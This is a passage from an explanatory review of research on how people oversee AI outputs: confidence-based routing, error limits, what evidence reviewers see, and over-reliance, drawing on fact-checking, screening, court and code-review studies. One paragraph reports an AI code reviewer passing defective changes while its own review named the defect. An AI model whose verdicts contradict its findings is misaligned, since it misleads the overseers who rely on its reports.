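Splitting questions into smaller ones worked best on web facts. For example, a question about who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born can be split into separate lookups. People handled almost half of the smaller questions in this dataset. Together, people and the model answered 11 of the 20 original questions correctly, more than either did alone, though 20 is a very small sample. On long stories, people received only 0.5% of the smaller questions, so the 10 correct answers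 there came almost entirely from the model.

The method failed on the science questions, most of which required considering several constraints at once. For some, the model answered every smaller question with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a person and still reached the wrong final answer.

The model got all 17 deception cases wrong. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the review of that conversation into ten questions about gardening, including weeds and ways to keep cats away, with none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have got about half of these cases right, so the final step was probably not answering the original question. Anyone who splits up review work this way should check that the list of questions still includes the one the reviewer has to decide.

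Neither method improved the total. Routing with assisted people got 69.3% with two answers and 69.2% with smaller questions.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Model on its low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| With routing, no assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |
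| Separate cases for setting the threshold | No | Yes |

The most important difference between the two studies is on the low-confidence cases, where people outscored the model by 10.8 points in the first study and trailed it by 2.5 in the second. Sending cases to people who do slightly worse than the model cannot help on average, however well the router identifies the cases where the model's confidence is low.

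People probably fell behind because many of the questions were too hard for them. For example, the majority answer was wrong on all 11 of the very hard expert questions. A sentence that confuses a fact-checking model may be easy for anyone with a search engine to check, but a hard chemistry problem is difficult for people and models alike. The raters in both studies were online workers, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

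The second study also required more of the confidence scores. Jain and colleagues needed one score to work on a single task, while Xu and colleagues needed it to work on very different tasks, and it was uninformative on the deception task.

The stricter test may also explain part of the gap, but the results on the web-fact questions suggest that the task matters more. Of all the datasets, these questions were the most similar to the sentences in the first study. The model alone got 86.7% of them right, and routing raised that to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. The gain is three questions out of 180, so the match may be a coincidence.

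An organiser can check both conditions with the labelled cases from a pilot by sorting them into bands by the model's confidence and comparing people's accuracy with the model's in each band. If people aren't more accurate than the model in any band, routing by confidence will not raise accuracy. The organiser should check each type of case separately, because an overall average could hide a type for which confidence is useless for routing.

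### Setting an error limit for unreviewed answers

Some offices care less about raising accuracy than about how many answers they can safely release without review. Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to set the threshold for release in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. One model writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the case goes to an expert.

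Before launch, experts grade a pilot sample of the answers the system would have released. The office then approves a threshold only if strong statistical evidence shows that the error rate among released answers is below its limit. If several thresholds pass, the office picks the one that releases the most answers.

The number of answers experts must grade depends on the error limit. Suppose an office tests a single threshold, tolerates errors in 5% of released answers and wants 95% confidence. It needs 59 graded answers with no errors, because a system that was wrong 5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of answering 59 in a row correctly. If the experts find one error, the office needs 93 graded answers in total. Testing several thresholds requires more grading, because each one is another chance to approve a bad rule by luck.

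Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports with a 5% error limit. As the number of expert grades grew, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Raising the score threshold doesn't reliably fix this, because the smaller set of released answers can have a higher error rate.

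The guarantee assumes that the models and the mix of cases stay the same after the pilot, but in practice both change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites, where the cases differed so much from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset.

### Varying the number of human readers

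Routing can still send every case to at least one person. In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to one in which software first scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

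According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this software is a convolutional neural network, a type of AI widely used to recognise patterns in images. It is not a generative model, and it gives the radiologist a score and marks on the scan but no written argument that could persuade them.

Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard system. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Doctors found cancers between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

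The score here measures the risk of cancer, not the software's uncertainty. A scan that scores 10 gets a second reader because the software rates it as high risk, so the extra attention goes where a miss is most likely to be fatal. A newsroom could similarly assign two fact-checkers to the claims that would cause the most harm if wrong.

In another screening programme, described in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 80% of 1,254 cancers received the top AI score, compared with about 9% of examinations without cancer. However, 26 of the cancers received the lowest score. The programme would have missed them if nobody had read the lowest-scoring scans, which is a good reason to have one person read every scan.

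The Swedish trial does not show how much of the benefit came from changing the number of readers, because radiologists in the software group also saw the software's scores and marks. The trial also had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added.

### The cases that nobody sees

One objection to routing is that people who see only hard cases may lose their sense of the ordinary ones. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but about 40% of those below the threshold. A reviewer who saw only the sentences below the threshold could easily conclude that the model is poor and start to reject good answers or find fault with sound sentences.

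In both studies, the unassisted people worked through a mix of easy and hard cases, and the researchers picked out the low-confidence ones afterwards. Neither study tested people who get only hard cases, so the 71.3% might be lower or higher for reviewers who read difficult sentences all day. Jain and colleagues point out that early research on routing often ignored how the system changes people's performance.

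The office can add a random sample of the model's high-confidence cases to the reviewers' queue without marking them. Reviewers then keep seeing ordinary work, and the office can estimate how often the model's high-confidence answers are wrong. A rise in that rate is a sign that the confidence threshold needs resetting.

The sample has to be fairly large. With the figures above, 100 confident sentences would contain about eight of the model's errors, and the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. With 400 sentences, the range narrows to roughly 5% to 11%, but reviewers would have 680 sentences to check instead of 280.

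The office also shouldn't let a reviewer's verdict automatically replace the model's on these sampled cases. On sentences where the model was confident, people were right about 82% of the time and the model about 92%, so many of the apparent model errors would be the reviewer's mistakes. A second, more expert reviewer should settle the disagreements before anyone counts them or changes the threshold. Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from three specially trained raters per sentence, and a similar small group could settle these disagreements.

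## Choosing what the reviewer sees: verdicts, reasons, evidence or criticism

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the office has to decide how much of the model's work to show. In one example from Jain and colleagues, a fact-checking model assessed the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It searched the web and found that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg. It inferred from these figures that strawberries are a good source and rated the claim accurate, with 95% confidence. A reviewer could see all of this, only the rating, or only the two figures and their sources.

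The table lists the main forms of help in order of how strongly they push the reviewer towards a particular answer, strongest first. The criticism in the third row is invented.

| Form of help | In the strawberry example | What it saves the reviewer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with confidence | "Accurate, 95%" | Nearly all the work, if the reviewer accepts it | It offers nothing to check, so the reviewer must trust it or start from scratch |
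| Verdict with reasons | "Accurate, because 58.8 mg is more than a day's needs" | Working out an argument | A fluent argument can make a wrong verdict convincing |
| Criticism | "The claim doesn't say how many strawberries" | Looking for faults | Some faults are invented, and the reviewer may stop looking for others |
| Cited passages | The two figures, quoted with links | Searching, and picking out the lines that matter | The model may have left out a passage that points the other way |
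| Bare search results | A list of pages with short extracts | Thinking of search terms | The pages may be irrelevant or unreliable, and reading them takes time |

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues compared most of these forms on the 280 low-confidence sentences from their routing experiment. The model's verdict was right for only 60.5% of those sentences. The researchers divided online workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different screen.

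One group worked without help. Another saw the model's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" consisting of two full outputs, one in favor of the sentence's accuracy and one against it. Every screen with help carried a warning that the material could be misleading.

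The table shows how often individual raters were right. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
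| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the model was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, so the overall gain nearly disappeared. When the model's confidence was added as well, raters were right 84% of the time when the model was right but still did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

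Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. This is surprising, because the score on these sentences was never above 62%, and even 65% was labeled on screen as low. Raters who saw the verdict alone were less accurate than unaided raters on the model's errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations worked because the model's research was often better than its conclusions, so a reader who sees only the quotations can still reach the right answer when the model's verdict is wrong. A program also checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters did not have to worry about invented ones.

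The debate did not work as well, even though it gave raters both sides. It put twice as much text on the screen as the next longest form, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both answers. Raters may have ignored the debate.

The case for quotations is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the gain from quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Quotations clearly beat only two of the other forms, the debate and the verdict with confidence. Every form of help, including quotations, made raters slower, and bare search results slowed them the most.

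Paying for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. In a further experiment, raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did clearly worse on those sentences. Bonuses did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because a path that runs through a wall is much easier to spot than a bad argument about facts.

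Jain and colleagues then combined the quotations with routing. In a new round, 264 people saw quotations while rating the 280 low-confidence sentences, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of them. With these verdicts, routing had a total accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided people.

Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The unaided ratings were from the first round, while people from all the earlier rounds could take part in the new one. Later, routing to more practised people who worked unaided reached 90.3%.

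### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that explanations and sources affect people differently. They asked 308 American adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

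| What came with Theta's answer | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Sources improved accuracy in both columns. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit when Theta was wrong, much as reasoning and a verdict did in the fact-checking experiment.

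Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Some participants also said that an answer was more credible just because it had sources. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, but that trust could be dangerous with a model that cites poor ones.

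Contradictions in an explanation also helped some people spot wrong answers. The wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants who saw one were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the consistent explanations. With only three such questions, the difference could have other causes. About 70% of participants still accepted the wrong answer, although the explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. An office that shows reviewers the reasoning could use software to highlight contradictions rather than rely on reviewers to notice them.

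### Court files: a verdict beside the line that supports it

A court study had much better results with verdicts. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt-collection cases each year. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

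The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant that checks seven requirements and cites the case file for each recommendation. One requirement concerns the date of the debtor's last payment. The company suing must state the date in its complaint and support it with evidence in a sworn declaration, and it must have filed the complaint within four years of that date. The review works as follows:

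1. Software converts the case file, which averages about 55 pages, into text and stores each page separately.
2. For each part of the requirement, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match a prepared query.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the lines and tables that bear on the question.
4. A program looks for each copied passage in the original file. It replaces the copy with the exact original wording and discards anything it cannot find.
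5. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation. In one case, it marked the first part "Satisfied" because a line on page 2 of the complaint gave the date as December 4, 2022.
6. The reviewer reads the quoted line, can open the page to see it highlighted, and decides whether the case satisfies that part.

The reviewer does the same for the declaration and the time limit. The requirement fails if any part fails. Step 4 protects the reviewer from invented quotations but not from omitted ones. If a bank statement elsewhere in the file gives a different date and the software does not retrieve that page, the recommendation will look just as well supported.

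The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant and compared 204 case reviews from each group. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together | Time saved |
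|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of companies that owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

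Students using the assistant did better than either unaided students or the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But their average lead over the assistant was only about one point, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this lead was more than chance. The improvement over unaided students is much better established.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because defects were rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirements in each group's reviews were defective, so a student who approved everything would have been right 93.8% of the time. Students with the assistant averaged 93.7%. The assistant's value is easier to see in the two kinds of error, calculated here from the published rates.

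| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | About 140 | About 75 |

The assistant mostly stopped students from rejecting sound requirements. It also helped them catch more defects, but most of that gain came from one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint. For that requirement, the number caught rose from 11 to 17 out of 18. On the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught one fewer.

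Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but still over-relied on it at times, accepting some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The time limit also complicates the comparison. When it ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement "satisfied", which would usually be right but would miss any defect the student had not reached. This could have raised the slower group's accuracy while making it miss more defects.

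Court staff may benefit more or less than the students did. They have more experience but less time, and the students worked from a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. The court had also been far more lenient than the students. In a sample of 92 requests, it rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court.

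### Why the verdicts helped in court

Worledge and colleagues' explanation is that checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. A student may spend most of the time searching 55 pages for one date, but a student shown the quoted line can confirm it in seconds. The time savings were largest for the four requirements that involve looking through many pages for specific facts. Tracing who owned a debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved there was smaller and could be due to chance.

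A quotation leaves more to judge in fact-checking than in court review. In fact-checking, the reader has to decide whether the website is reliable, whether the quotation covers the whole claim and whether other sources disagree. A court reviewer works with a closed file and often has to check whether a particular document contains a particular statement.

The assistant was also far more accurate, averaging about 93%, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checking model on its low-confidence sentences. This matters because, if raters kept responding to right and wrong verdicts at the rates Jain and colleagues reported, showing the reasoning and verdict would give higher accuracy than showing quotations alone once the model was right on more than about 74% of cases. Reviewers would still catch fewer of the model's errors, so quotations alone would remain the better choice for an office that mainly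 wants people to correct the model.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The court study also had no group that saw the quoted lines without a recommendation, so the quoted lines alone may have produced the whole benefit. An office setting up such a system could test this in its pilot by comparing reviewers who see the quoted lines with and without a recommendation. The pilot should use the model's accuracy on the cases reviewers will see, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy if reviewers are sent only the uncertain cases.

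### Criticism: missed faults and invented ones

A model can also criticise the work under review by listing possible faults, and the reviewer decides which are real. Much of the research concerns computer code, where a fault often has a clear description and someone can test whether it exists.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT, was an influential early example. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

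CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial problems. Longer reviews listed more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers could adjust the length, but they did not know which balance between the two would help human reviewers most.

Reviewers who were given CriticGPT's comments to edit wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, however, and people working alone invented the fewest bugs. The reviewers with CriticGPT's comments often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, rather than by finding what the model had missed.

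In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism to hand. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave a substantially lower rating in 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which explains some of the gap, and the criticism may also have convinced some people of faults that weren't there.

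Criticism can also direct attention away from other faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers each to review three small programs with planted faults: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that covered every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI. The developers completed 72 reviews in total.

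Developers who were given a review to start from mostly looked at the lines it mentioned, and they kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. With GPT-4's review, they found more minor issues than when they worked without help, but no more serious ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code, which better models will not necessarily change.

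There is some evidence of the same drawback in industry. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but they also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer on average to close.

OpenAI's later code reviewer makes fewer comments so that developers will take them seriously. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, propose that a comment is worth showing when this sum is positive:

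chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves an average of 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. One with a 20% chance saves 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer is better off without it. The break-even point is a chance of one in three. If missing the bug would mean ten hours of later work, the break-even point falls to about 4%, so a tool that looks for dangerous faults should show comments that would be too unreliable to show elsewhere.

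Tufano and colleagues found that even a correct comment about a minor fault can draw attention away from a serious one, and the formula leaves this effect out. It also requires a decent estimate of the chance that a comment is right.

At OpenAI, programmers change their code after 52.7% of the review tool's comments. That suggests the comments are often useful but doesn't prove they are right, especially as programmers often use OpenAI's own coding model to make the change. The tool also comments sparingly, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

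A model's verdict can also be worse than its criticism. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of the wrong changes, and in 16 of those cases its review named the defect. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have had no warning about any of the 28. An office that uses such a tool should therefore show reviewers the tool's comments on work it passes as well as work it rejects.

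### More doubt but no more editing

Better evidence may change what reviewers think of a model without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the papers. It marks claims that lack support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Ordinary citations can show what supports an answer but not what it omits.

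Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source citations for another. Each task was to improve an AI-written text of about 300 words. One text compared four papers on missions to Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against critics. With PaperTrail, the researchers' average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they edited the text about as much, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations on a scale where 1 means no edits. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

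This is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the score counts edits whether or not they fixed anything. A researcher who checked every claim, found no problems and changed nothing would get the same score as one who never read the text. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

The participants' comments suggest they wanted to check more than they did. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. More than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and reported spending less time revising and checking than they otherwise would have.

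## Choosing when the model speaks, and how much effort to demand

An office must decide when to show the reviewer the model's help, as well as what help to show. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict with the file starts from that verdict, while one who has already written down an answer can only use it to reconsider. The work can be ordered in four main ways.

| Order | What it protects | What it costs |
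|---|---|---|
| The model answers first and the reviewer starts from its answer | Time, and any good idea the reviewer would have missed | The reviewer's own view of the case, which nobody can recover afterwards |
| The reviewer answers first, then sees the model's answer and may revise | A record of unaided judgment | Time, and good advice if reviewers cling to their first answer |
| Both answer separately and someone compares the answers | Two readings that cannot influence each other | The full work twice, plus the work of settling disagreements |
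| The reviewer states a judgment and the model writes it out | The reviewer's responsibility for the verdict | A wrong judgment may come back with a convincing argument attached |

An office can also add friction to these orders, meaning extra effort that people must make before they can accept the model's output.

### Forcing people to think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested friction before chatbots were common. It borrowed the "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's quick, habitual judgment. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

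Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before seeing them. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

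The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three steps did not differ clearly from one another.

Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which suggests that the friction also did some harm. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%. That drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if friction also made people ignore good suggestions.

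Whether forcing steps improve total accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the two effects stayed the same size, the steps would lower total accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would lower it by between two and three points. An office might still accept that loss to catch serious errors.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved on the questions the AI got wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both improved at choosing which ingredient to remove.

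### Doctor first or model first

A suggestion shown from the start can strongly influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. When the category was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not compare showing the suggestion before and after the radiologists made their own judgment, and the suggestions came without any written argument.

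*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, did compare orders, using a customised version of GPT-4. The trial enrolled 70 American doctors from December 2024 to January 2025 and gave them up to six written cases based on real patients. In the model-first group, doctors read the model's analysis before answering. In the doctor-first group, they answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised their answers. The model could also compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise each set.

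| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. But the model-first group scored clearly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, so part of their improvement may be due to seeing the case twice.

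The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. With a model this accurate, a working order that pulls doctors towards its answers will tend to raise their scores. The same pull could do harm with a weaker model or on harder cases, but there were few opportunities to observe such harm in this trial.

The doctor-first order also influenced the model. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the prompt already contained them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model listed all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the prompt contained them and in 3% when it did not. An office that wants an independent second opinion should run the model on the file alone and save the result before anyone adds the reviewer's answer.

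If the reviewer also answers before seeing the model's result, neither can anchor the other. The drawback is that they may often disagree, and each disagreement would need a third look. On the questions that Shi and colleagues used, either the people or the model, but not both, were right 28% of the time.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Even answers produced separately can rest on the same evidence. Suppose a fact-checker and a model both start from even odds that a claim is true, and each finds evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same news report, the probability is still 80%.

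*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for mistaking this kind of agreement for independent confirmation. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when the mistake makes people less accurate. In their model, the person and the AI each hold pieces of evidence called cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person decides by the sign of a weighted sum:

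(weight on own evidence × own evidence) + (weight on AI × AI's evidence)

Evidence is measured in log-odds, which are added where odds would be multiplied. When both sides have equally strong evidence, the best weight for each is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the share of cues they have in common. The weight is 1 with no overlap, two-thirds when half the cues are shared, and one-half when all of them are. A person who ignores the overlap always gives both sides a weight of 1.

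When the person and the AI have equally strong evidence, this mistake makes the person too confident but doesn't change the verdict, because doubling both weights doesn't change the sign of the sum. Verdicts can get worse when the AI has less evidence than the person and the person already has most of it. If a person trusts the AI fully and already knows 90% of its cues, its advice lowers accuracy unless it has at least 80% as much evidence as the person. The loss is small. By the same formulas, someone who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% at worst.

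For a reviewer, the bigger danger is probably false confidence. An office that closes every case on which the reviewer and the model agree may miss errors that arise when both relied on the same bad source. Recording the sources behind each answer would let the office see whether the agreement adds any evidence. Kong and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack instead of what they already know.

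Their evidence that people make this mistake is limited. They analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a model's response. They estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. With these data, they could rule out complete correlation neglect but could not measure partial neglect. Overlap may be much higher when a fact-checker and a model search the same web pages.

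### The reviewer judges and the model writes

Another way to keep the verdict with the reviewer is to let the model do only the writing. Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026), in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, developed a process for this:

1. The reviewer enters a topic and a judgment, such as "The novelty of this paper is good."
2. The model writes one or more possible comments, with support from the paper.
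3. The reviewer checks whether each comment says what they meant, whether its evidence is real and sufficient, and whether the reasoning connects the evidence to the judgment.
4. The reviewer accepts a comment, rejects it or asks for a change, such as stronger evidence.

Six people tried the process on 14 papers in 81 interactions. Their inputs averaged 17.5 words, and nearly half contained only a topic and a judgment. They accepted the model's text immediately in 72.8% of interactions, accepted it after changes in 11.1% and rejected it in 16.1%. On average they preferred the process to writing from scratch, and they felt responsible for the finished reviews because the claims were their own.

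The study did not compare these reviews with unaided ones, and immediate acceptance doesn't prove that anyone checked the evidence. The process can also encourage confirmation bias like that seen in audits, because a reviewer who wrongly thinks a paper lacks novelty may receive a well-written case for that view. Asking the model for the best evidence against the judgment as well might help, but the study did not test this.

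A quarter of the rejected texts came from hedged inputs, in which the reviewer expressed doubt or asked a question. Others came from inputs that were very short or referred to papers the system could not open. Lu and colleagues conclude that inputs should be clear, definitive and specific. That advice is awkward for review work, because an honest reviewer sometimes has to admit to not knowing.

### How wrong advice displaces "I don't know"

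*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 participants answered six questions about films and could always say they didn't know. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult a model declined 6% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

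The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model fails on, about small visual details that online text rarely mentions, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, got almost all of them wrong, although newer models often answered five of the six correctly. If the advice had been right, fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often access to AI does harm.

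In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table below comes from the third and fourth of these studies. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Model on request, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
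| Model shown automatically, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Alone, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Model on request, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Model shown automatically, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

People with the model gave fewer right answers than people alone, so the advice must have led some to give up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In an experiment that also measured confidence, the average rating when no money was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people alone and 75.9 for people with access to the model.

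Showing advice only on request gave little protection, because most people requested it. Without money at stake, they asked for it on 5.27 of the six questions on average. With money at stake, they asked on 4.53 and answered somewhat more questions correctly, but they still declined to answer far less often than people working alone.

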